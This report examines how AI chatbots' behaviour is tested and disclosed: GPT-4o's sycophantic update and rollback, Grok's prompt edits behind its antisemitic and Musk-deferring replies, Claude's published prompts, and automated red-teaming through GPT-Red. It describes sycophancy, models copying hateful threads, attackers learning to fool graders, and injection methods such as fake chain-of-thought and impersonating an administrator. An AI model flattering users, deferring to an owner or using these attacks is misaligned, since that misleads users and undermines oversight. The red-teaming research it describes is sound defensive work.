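OpenAI said the restored model, GG, had "more balanced responses". GG was more balanced than HH, but Altman had written before the rollback that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

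Altman and other leaders had also received a wave of emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI didn't release GG until March 27, so some of those emails may concern an even earlier model. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three cases in which the person died. The Times didn't sort the cases by version, so readers can't tell from its investigation how many involved HH, which was available for less than a week.

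Comparing GPT-4o before and after the rollback would have accurately shown a large improvement. But to find out whether the restored version was acceptable, OpenAI needed a standard that didn't depend on the withdrawn update.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let volunteers try some updates early in an "alpha" phase, and to announce even subtle changes with an explanation of their known limitations.

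Outsiders can't see launches that OpenAI blocks, so the first promise is hard to check. The closest public case is a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025 after less than a week. OpenAI had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring then detected more content flags. The company published the reason for the withdrawal, but it acted after release and on an automated signal, so the case doesn't show whether a tester's unease could now stop a launch. The release notes through August 2026 don't mention an alpha phase for any update.

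Later models offer limited evidence about the sycophancy tests OpenAI promised. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, according to the Times. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so its results are weak evidence of what the new tests contributed. OpenAI's notes also record an October 3 update that trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress, with guidance from mental health experts. That update may explain the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found between August and October, but the notes include no scores that would confirm it.

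OpenAI's update notes became more informative. In August 2024 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o but admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the answers differed. By March 2026 it was explaining in an entry that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers, such as telling users they would never believe what came next. But when it announced in January 2026 that it had edited a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, it didn't publish the new wording. Anyone who wants to compare the two versions still has to extract them.

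The company disclosed some changes late. On February 4, 2026, it said that it had shortened the model's thinking time on January 10 and had accidentally also shortened the "Extended" setting. For more than three weeks, people who had chosen this setting, the longest, got less reasoning than before, and the notes had no entry about it. A voice upgrade in June 2025 came with a section on known limitations. The entries for the 2026 updates to the Instant models have no such section, although the promise was about incremental updates like these.

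OpenAI had also said it would let users choose from several default personalities, which it presented as a way to avoid having one default for 500 million people. It did so, but one of the choices, Nerdy, introduced another badly judged reward signal, the one behind the goblins. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

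### What researchers can still test

Researchers outside OpenAI probably never had access to HH through the API. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported at HH's release that it was available only in ChatGPT and "not yet accessible to developers via the API". OpenAI wrote in its notes for the March version that it was in the API, but didn't mention the API in its notes for April. The rollback began three days after the release was complete. For those few days, people could talk to HH in the app, where their own memories and settings influenced the answers. The surviving evidence is mostly the two leaked prompts and screenshots, including one of ChatGPT urging a Reddit user to invest $30,000 in a joke product.

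In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, a writer whose team had built tests for dangerous AI behaviour asks what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. Only OpenAI can answer that for HH, provided it kept the weights.

GG was available for longer. It entered the API as chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that no longer works, and OpenAI said it planned to bring the same improvements to a dated model. GPT-4o can still be queried in late 2026, since OpenAI lists two dated versions, from August and November 2024, as working until January 14, 2027. Both are older than GG and HH, so asking them about a soggy cereal cafe shows how GPT-4o behaved before the 2025 updates. This is a useful baseline, but a sensible answer wouldn't show that OpenAI had fixed the problem of April 2025. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a retired model after January by paying for dedicated capacity.

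## Grok in 2025: system prompts published and changed in public

Outsiders could compare ChatGPT's prompts from April 2025 only because someone had extracted them. A few weeks later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot, Grok, on GitHub, a file-hosting site for programmers that shows every edit with its date. Grok is both a chat assistant and an account on the social network X, where people tag @grok under a post and the bot replies in public. xAI blamed faulty instructions for several of Grok's failures in 2025. Outsiders could check those explanations against the published prompts for a few edits, but the lines xAI blamed for the worst failure had never appeared there.

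### Two edits that skipped review

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on the platform and then asked how it had reached its answer. Grok said it had instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee had made it without asking anyone, that Musk wasn't involved, and that the company reversed it once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). In a since-deleted post, he also wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to do.

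This failure is unusually easy to trace because the line describes the behaviour almost literally and users could read it. But the prompt did not show who was responsible. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes this as the company ordering Grok to suppress criticism of Musk, while Babuschkin blamed one new employee.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic (Neowin, 2025). The company did not name the person responsible, who had bypassed its review process for prompts.

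A chatbot that answers a question about a pitcher's salary by discussing South Africa is probably following an instruction sent with every message, such as one in the system prompt. The cause of another failure that week is less clear. Grok posted that it was "skeptical" of the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and later posted that a programming error was responsible. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because the model can't inspect the software around it.

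xAI responded by publishing its prompts and promising that employees would no longer be able to change them without review. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, notes that xAI also promised regular updates. The repository opened after the incident, so it was no help in checking what the May instruction had said.

### Two explanations for July 8

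Over the weekend of July 4, xAI edited the published prompt, adding instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". On July 8, the Grok bot on X praised Hitler, linked people with Jewish surnames to extreme left-wing activism and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused the bot's replies that evening.

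Most early coverage blamed the published lines because the failure came so soon after them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, had already connected the new instructions to users' complaints that morning. Two days later, Czopek quoted Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute as saying that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond.

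xAI gave a different account late on Friday, July 11, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company had updated "an upstream code path", apparently meaning code that runs before the model receives its input. The update added a set of deprecated instructions, old ones that were no longer supposed to be in use, and it stayed live for 16 hours. Staff then ran ablations and identified three "operative lines". One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect that in its response. The third asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had made the bot follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

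The timing fits, since 16 hours after 11 p.m. Pacific time is 3 p.m. (6 p.m. Eastern), and Czopek reports that Grok's account disowned its earlier posts at about that time. The mechanism also fits some of the replies, since Grok made the remark about surnames in response to a troll account that had used a Jewish name to provoke people. It fits others less well, since Grok sometimes produced Nazi references unprompted, according to Engadget.

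The deprecated code also can't explain anything Grok wrote before Monday night. MS NOW's opinion piece *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a thread from the preceding weekend in which a user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films. Grok answered yes and named Jewish executives. The piece cites an NBC News report that Grok had criticised "antisemitic myths" on the same subject before the weekend's edit. Grok's replies can vary, and xAI may have made other changes privately, as the piece acknowledges. Still, the published edit better explains the weekend replies, and the deprecated lines may better explain Tuesday's.

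### What removing a line can prove

Ablating a prompt takes little compute because it requires no retraining. Suppose a prompt has 20 lines and the tester wants to detect a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%, which requires about 430 attempts on each version. Testing the full prompt and the 20 versions with one line missing would need about 9,000 replies (21 × 430). A company that can generate and grade replies automatically could do that in well under the three days xAI took.

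A tester can show what a line does in a given setting by removing it and changing nothing else, as Team A did with its refund sentence. xAI did not publish failure rates, the number of replies, or a list of the lines it had tested and cleared. Anthropic at least gave a test result when it blamed one line of Claude Code's prompt.

Figures alone wouldn't settle the dispute between xAI and the press, because the two sets of lines could have worked together, as the three changes did in the invented GPT-4o example. Suppose the failure rates were these:

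| Lines in the prompt (invented example) | Replies that fail |
|---|---|
| Neither set | 0% |
| Only the published "politically incorrect" line | 1% |
| Only the deprecated lines | 2% |
| Both | 12% |

Removing the deprecated lines from the full prompt cuts failures from 12% to 1%, and removing the published line instead cuts them to 2%. xAI could therefore truthfully call the deprecated lines operative, and its critics could say the same of the published line.

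Removing one line at a time can also miss a cause. Two of xAI's three lines overlap, since a bot that replies like a human will probably pick up the tone of a conversation. If either line alone is enough to make Grok copy a thread, removing only one changes nothing, and the tester will wrongly conclude that neither matters. xAI said it had run "experiments" as well as ablations, and these may have tested the lines in combination.

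Ablating the prompt also can't rule out the model as a cause, because the weights stay the same throughout. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying language model, but the ablations support only the claim about the instructions. The programmer Ian Bicking made this objection before xAI published its account. Willison, in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, quotes him as saying that other models can't be pushed into Nazism by adjusting a system prompt. Bicking argued that if an edit did unlock the behaviour in Grok, that itself pointed to a looser approach to safety at xAI.

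Bicking offered no test of his claim about other models, but a researcher could test it by adding xAI's three lines to the system prompts of several companies' models and having them all reply to the same posts. If only Grok failed, the lines and the weights would both be causes, and developers could intervene in either. Nobody outside xAI can repeat the original test exactly, because xAI released only three quotations from the deprecated instructions, the account removed many of its replies, and Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 the next day.

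### The published prompt and the running prompt

Willison checked xAI's account against the repository and found that the line about offending people who are politically correct "isn't present in the history of their previous published system prompts". Like the press, he had first guessed that the published lines caused the failure, and he added a correction to the post where he said so after xAI gave its explanation.

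He suggested that xAI make the repository update automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, which would prevent the delays and omissions of employees copying prompts by hand. Automatic updates might still not have published the July instructions, which xAI said entered through the code and not through an edit to the current prompt. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the published files as templates, which software fills in before sending them to the model. A record that included the deprecated lines would have to capture the finished text the model receives, and on X that text also contains users' posts.

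The repository showed the weekend's edit promptly, which may have misled people. They could read the "politically incorrect" line but had no way of knowing about the others, so they blamed that one, as some had blamed the leaked "vibe" line in ChatGPT's prompt that April.

| Change to Grok's instructions in 2025 | How outsiders learned of it | Could they read it in the repository? |
|---|---|---|
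| February: ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | Users questioned Grok | No, xAI had not opened it |
| May 14: give a set response on a political topic | Odd replies, then xAI's statement | No, xAI opened it afterwards |
| July 4 weekend: politically incorrect claims, media bias | The published prompt | Yes |
| July 7: deprecated instructions return through code | Replies on July 8, then xAI's statement | No |
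| July 13 to 15: stop deferring to Musk | The published prompt and xAI's statement | Yes |

It was also hard to tell which prompt applied where. xAI keeps separate files for the chat assistant and the bot on X, and it replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 in the middle of the crisis. After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the line permitting politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt, but Grok 4's prompt contained it on July 11. The prompts that xAI published after its apology also allowed such claims if "empirical evidence" supported them. Readers could therefore disagree about whether xAI had withdrawn the line, depending on which file they read.

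### Grok 4 and a repair in two stages

Grok 4 came out on July 9, and users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts and cited his position in its reasoning. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that several people reproduced this, and that Grok also searched for his views when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

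The system prompt did not tell Grok 4 to do this. Willison thought the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and inferred that it should give Musk's opinion. Users found some support for his view by rewording the question. When they asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources.

By July 13, xAI had added a comment to the prompt saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On July 15 it published a statement that largely matched Willison's explanation, along with a new instruction. According to Willison (2025), the instruction required Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok".

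The same statement covered an aftereffect of July 8. Grok 4 has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral meme about the earlier failure and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added a line saying that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences. It later added "even when asked" to the ban on searching in such cases, which suggests that the first wording hadn't been enough. The line probably also makes it harder for Grok to describe what it did on July 8, since third-party sources are also where it would find an accurate account. xAI gave no figures in its statement for either the benefit or the drawback.

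These edits are the best documented in Grok's history, because anyone could read the old wording, the new wording and the company's reason, with dates. The planned fix to the model can't be traced in the same way, since a change to the weights would not appear in a repository of prompts. If Grok later stopped searching for Musk's views, readers of the repository couldn't tell whether the added line or the new training was responsible. Grok 4 also came with little other documentation, and Fortune (2025) reported in mid-July that xAI had released it without publishing any safety report.

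### Forty-one questions under old prompts

In September 2025 the New York Times used the published prompts to test how changes to Grok's instructions affected its political answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that journalists put the same 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. WUSF (2025) reports that the study covered thousands of answers, which helps to separate real shifts from the normal variation between replies.

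One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of May 16, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the prompt of July 6, Grok answered that the data associated the left with more violent incidents.

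By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder's summary understates this result, saying only that Grok "still leaned left" on these social issues. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also reports that the social answers moved.

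The count is weaker evidence of an overall move to the right than the headlines suggest. If 21 of the 41 answers moved right and 14 moved left, a split at least that uneven would happen about 31% of the time even if each change were equally likely to go either way. The difference between topics is more informative. Instructions to distrust the media seem to have moved economic answers in the direction Musk wanted and social answers the opposite way, so the people writing the prompt could change Grok's politics more easily than they could control the direction of the change.

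The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This in effect ablates the whole prompt, and it's good evidence that the slant came from the instructions, provided the business version runs on the same weights as the public one.

Sending old prompts through the API may not reproduce the chatbot that people used at the time. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on July 9, between the July 6 and July 11 prompts. If the reporters used one model throughout, they isolated the effect of the prompts, but their results may differ from what people on X saw. If they switched models at the right date, they came closer to users' experience but could no longer tell how much of the July shift came from the prompts. The API also leaves out the code around the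 bot, which supplied the earlier posts in a thread and, for 16 hours, the deprecated instructions. A test of the published July 8 prompt would therefore omit the lines that xAI held responsible for what happened that day. The API and the product can differ for other reasons, as Kirgis and colleagues found with GPT-4o, and an API may even add instructions of its own. In *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, Willison describes asking GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API in August 2025, with his own system prompt in place. It gave the right date, so the model had received text that he hadn't sent.

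### Claude's published prompts

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for the Claude website and apps in August 2024, before xAI published Grok's, although Neowin described xAI as the first frontier AI company to publish its system prompts. Anthropic's archive starts with Claude 3 in July 2024 and keeps old versions beside new ones. By November 2025, it had three entries each for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to the Future of Life Institute.

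Willison turned Anthropic's archive into something closer to xAI's repository. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), he describes copying each prompt to GitHub and dating it to the day Anthropic published it, so readers can compare any two versions line by line. The copying runs once a day. An OpenAI model summarises the changes, because Willison doesn't trust Claude to summarise instructions that may also influence it.

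A system prompt can be read partly as a history of findings. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares the instructions to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did what they forbid. Claude Opus 4.6's prompt told it to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that the rule was gone from the next version, presumably because the new model no longer overused those words. In September 2026 the same rule appeared in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which is from another model family. The likeliest explanation is that retraining had removed the habit in one model and that it persisted or came back in another, but Anthropic gave no reason for either change.

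Larger changes are also published without reasons, so readers have to guess at them. Fable 5.1's prompt, for example, gained a long section telling the model not to reproduce song lyrics. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence, since the section appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics in its training data. He may well be right, but a red team could also have found the model reproducing lyrics, and the published text would look the same.

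A deleted rule is even harder to interpret. Fable 5's prompt let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, but Fable 5.1's did not mention this. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model still described rules for ending conversations, and attributed them to instructions that Anthropic adds after the core prompt depending on which features are switched on. Models can be wrong about their own input, but this account is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it publishes only one version of the core prompt. So a deleted line may mean that training has fixed the problem, that Anthropic has dropped the rule, or that the rule has moved somewhere outsiders can't read. Any of these could also explain why the same update removed rules meant to keep users from becoming dependent on Claude, such as one against inviting people to continue a conversation.

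The archive also omits the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use. In April 2026 Willison got a list of 23 tools by asking Claude. Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code either, so the line that lowered that product's scores the same month would not have appeared in any comparison of published versions.

### Both records in 2026

Anthropic's public record of its prompts has grown since 2025, but in late May 2026 SourcePulse showed the last change to xAI's repository as six months old. xAI had edited Grok's instructions several times in one week in July 2025, so it seems more likely that the company stopped publishing its changes than that it stopped making them. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major laboratory that publishes the prompts of its chat products, so he evidently no longer counted xAI.

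xAI did publish much more of another product that summer, again after a scandal. Users had discovered that Grok Build, its programming tool, was uploading their entire code repositories to the company's storage. The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* reports that xAI disabled the uploads and released the tool's source code to rebuild trust. The code includes the tool's prompts and the software that assembles them, which the earlier repository lacked. It also shows that the company's attitude to secrecy was no longer the one Babuschkin had described. According to Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), the main prompt contains no instruction to keep itself secret, but the prompts for the tool's sub-agents, which handle parts of a task, forbid them to reveal theirs to users. The upload code remained in the release in disabled form, and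 Huxiu notes that xAI could in theory switch it back on without updating the software on users' computers.

Even a complete and current archive of prompts would leave out the weights and the filters. Neither company's archive records the failures that led to an edit, or how often they occurred before and after it. xAI explained its July 15, 2025 edits in a separate post on X, which people can still read in Willison's copy, among other places.

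## Attacker models inside the training loop, from DeepMind to GPT-Red

Neither company's archive of prompts covers training, where a newer kind of red-teaming has its effect. Developers have one language model write attacks on another, then train the second model on those attacks. An attacker model can write far more attacks than the crowdworkers of 2019 to 2022 did, and the developer can measure how often its attacks still succeed after the training. Outsiders can check that measurement only if they can use the attacker model, and OpenAI does not share GPT-Red, the attacker behind its 2026 results.

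### One model questions another

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot that DeepMind had made by adding a prompt to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the test questions. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected from human attackers, classified each reply as offensive or not.

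The team generated questions in four ways. In zero-shot generation, they gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, with no examples, and let it continue. Gopher produced 500,000 different questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. In few-shot generation, the team added five of these questions to the prompt as examples, favouring the ones that had worked. This drew more offensive replies with about the same variety of questions. In supervised learning, they trained Gopher further on the successful questions. This worked about as often as few-shot generation but gave less variety. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded Gopher according to how offensive the judge rated each reply. With the most aggressive setting, this attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time.

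Models and people attacked differently. Among the opening questions from Xu's workers, 36% were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. The attacker models therefore better showed how the chatbot treated people who weren't provoking it. Of the 100 phrases most likely to mark a reply as offensive, 37 never appeared in the workers' conversations.

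Changing the prompt also let the team look for other failures. When Gopher generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, 3,206 of the replies contained one, and in one case the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own. In another test, 1,709 replies repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. The chatbot also became more offensive as simulated conversations went on, which Xu and colleagues had also seen with human attackers.

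Some of these findings suggested a cause. For example, the chatbot often told a joke about dyslexic people, which the team found 546 times in its training data. Perez and colleagues suggested deleting such material before training the next model. They also suggested blocking certain phrases, adding better examples to the prompt, and giving a fixed answer to anyone who asked for a quotation. They didn't test any of these fixes, so the study doesn't show how much they would reduce the failure rates.

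### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

In the reinforcement learning runs that drew offensive replies most often, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had learned to ask the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, because that question often drew such a reply.

Suppose an attacker is rewarded for each success and has two attacks, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 60% of the time. If it uses the better one with probability q, its expected reward is 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. Using the weaker attack lowers its expected reward, even though that attack exposes a different flaw. Perez and colleagues countered this by penalizing the attacker for drifting too far from Gopher's original way of writing. As they weakened the penalty, the attacks succeeded more often but became less varied. A developer who wants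 to train a chatbot on the attacks needs variety, because a thousand versions of one question mostly train it against one weakness.

OpenAI researchers tried to get both. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, divided the work into two steps. First, a language model produced thousands of different goals for the attacker, some of them taken from requests that human red-teamers had written for Anthropic. Each goal came with its own yes-or-no question for an automatic grader, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise daily. Then the team trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to reach whatever goal it received, giving it several attempts in a row. The reward for an attempt was

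R = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

Because the terms are multiplied, an attacker can't make up for a failed attack by being original. The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and keeps it close to an example written for that goal. The difference term applies only to later attempts. To calculate it, the team represented each attack as a list of numbers, removed the part that reflected the goal, and compared the rest with the most similar earlier attempt. The attacker therefore got more reward for changing its tactics than for changing the subject. The team included the brevity term because attackers had found they could easily look different by adding arbitrary text.

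Beutel and colleagues tested the attackers by having them try to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe content. A higher number in the last column means more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Attacks that succeeded | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success, with a length penalty | 96% | 0.05 |
| Also rewarded for novelty by an earlier method | 69% | 0.21 |
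| Rewarded by the new method | 79% | 0.48 |

The new method kept most of the success and regained much of the variety, but a general content filter decided what counted as success. When the team checked whether the attackers had reached their assigned goals, the new method succeeded only 3% of the time. The attacker had mostly learned to draw out any response the filter would flag. The method did better at prompt injection, where success was judged only by whether the attack met its specific goal. There it succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker.

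Results also varied a lot between training runs. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker trained against an automatic grader may learn to fool the grader instead of finding the chatbot's real weaknesses. They did not retrain GPT-4 Turbo on the attacks, so this study also did not test a fix.

### Training attacker and defender together

An attacker trained against a fixed chatbot learns that chatbot's flaws, which the next update may remove. In self-play, attacker and defender train at the same time, so each has to keep adjusting to the other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both sides.

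Each round starts with a short description of a request, which may be harmful or harmless. The model first acts as attacker, disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious, and then replies as defender. It can reason in both roles, but neither role sees the other's reasoning. A separate judge then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gains by avoiding harmful replies and by refusing only harmful requests, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains on these counts.

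Suppose an attacker and a defender play a zero-sum game in which the judge gives every exchange a score r between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise r, the attacker tries to lower it, and a plain refusal always scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender must then average at least 0, because otherwise it would do better by refusing everything. No prompt can score below that average, or the attacker would switch to it, so the defender's reply to every prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe.

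This guarantee holds only if training reaches a perfect equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may not happen, and "safe" means only that the judge approves. A chatbot that refuses every request would also satisfy the guarantee, so the actual rewards include a penalty for refusing harmless requests.

In their experiments, self-play produced attacks 21.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The resulting defender scored 65.5% better on one jailbreak benchmark than a defender trained against fixed attackers. The team published its code, so others can run the whole loop.

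### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red on July 15, 2026, after using self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that specialises in prompt injection. OpenAI trained it from the weights of GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

OpenAI made most of the training environments by adapting tasks it already used to train its models. The defender might be searching the web, reading a user's email or editing code. Partway through, the software pauses the task and lets GPT-Red rewrite something the defender is about to read. In some environments, GPT-Red has to hide its instruction in an image, such as a banner on a web page. For direct prompt injection, where the attack comes in the chat itself, a message from the developer sets a rule that a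 program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. GPT-Red then writes a message with less authority to try to make the defender break the rule. Other environments cover jailbreaks.

A threat model specifies what an attacker can see and change. GPT-Red may alter one tool result or a few ordinary files, but not the tools themselves or the user's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest request and the text it will replace. It can also test a limited number of drafts on the defender, and sometimes it sees everything the defender did in response, including the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text. Few real attackers could see that much. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by using a format the tool would never produce, and rejected attacks receive no reward.

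GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack achieves its goal, such as getting simulated private data sent to an outside address. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the injected instruction and finishing the user's task. If the defender notices the attack and abandons the task, both lose, which can't happen in Liu and colleagues' game. Rewarding the finished task discourages the defender from becoming safe by doing less.

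OpenAI first tried self-play with one defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as DeepMind's had in 2022. Training against many defenders at once made it look for each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. In a separate test, an attacker that could read each response and revise its attack succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

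The attacks became more elaborate during training. Early ones simply told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later, an early version of GPT-Red began writing text that imitated the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treated the planted instruction as something it had already decided to do. Wallace and colleagues call this class of attack "fake chain-of-thought", and another research group discovered it independently around the same time.

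### GPT-Red against human attackers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest in 2025. The company rebuilt the scenarios without the human attacks and had GPT-Red write its own attacks against GPT-5.1. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the company reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

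Some of GPT-Red's lead over the human attackers comes from being able to test and revise its attacks, and the rest comes from its training. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack, and much better once it could test drafts on GPT-5.1. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind either success rate. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

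OpenAI also used GPT-Red against Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the live agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI says it disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards are being tested.

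In a third test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried ten data-theft tasks against a programming agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. This is the fairest test of what the training added because both attackers had the same tools, but ten tasks is a small sample.

### What the GPT-5.6 scores measure

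OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, a family of three models. It then reported that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against Sol, the most capable of the three. OpenAI had kept the test environments out of training, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker. Other tests differed more from the training.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | How it differed from training | Attacks that succeeded |
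|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | new environments | 0.05% |
| Fake chain-of-thought | an OpenAI attacker specialising in it | attacks of a familiar kind | 4.1% |
| Contest scenarios, attacked afresh | GPT-Red | new scenarios | under 4% |
| Indirect injections kept out of training | mostly GPT-Red | stronger attacks, or new datasets and tasks | from 11% to just under 50% |
| Contest attacks, replayed | people | different attackers | none, after one grading error |

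The second row is the attack class whose success rate OpenAI says it cut from over 95% to under 10%. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 defended against it 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 did so 95.9% of the time. This shows that training on a known class of attack can stop nearly all attacks of that class.

The fourth row is more informative about attacks that OpenAI hasn't seen. Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from every kind of task, and all programming tasks. GPT-5.6 did better than earlier models, but the failure rates are still far higher than 0.05%. The test is deliberately severe, and grading errors make a perfect score impossible, so these rates don't predict what an ordinary user would encounter.

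Only the last row has attackers unrelated to GPT-Red, and nobody had revised their attacks to work on GPT-5.6. Xu's replayed conversations had the same weakness. The third row allows revision, because GPT-Red could try drafts on GPT-5.6. But GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so GPT-Red's training could not adapt to the defenses GPT-5.6 gained. In 2019, Dinan's crowdworkers got past each new classifier once they had access to it. A comparable test of GPT-5.6 would use a new attacker trained against the finished model, or skilled people with time to study it.

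OpenAI also announced the 0.05% without the number of attempts, which would have to run to thousands.

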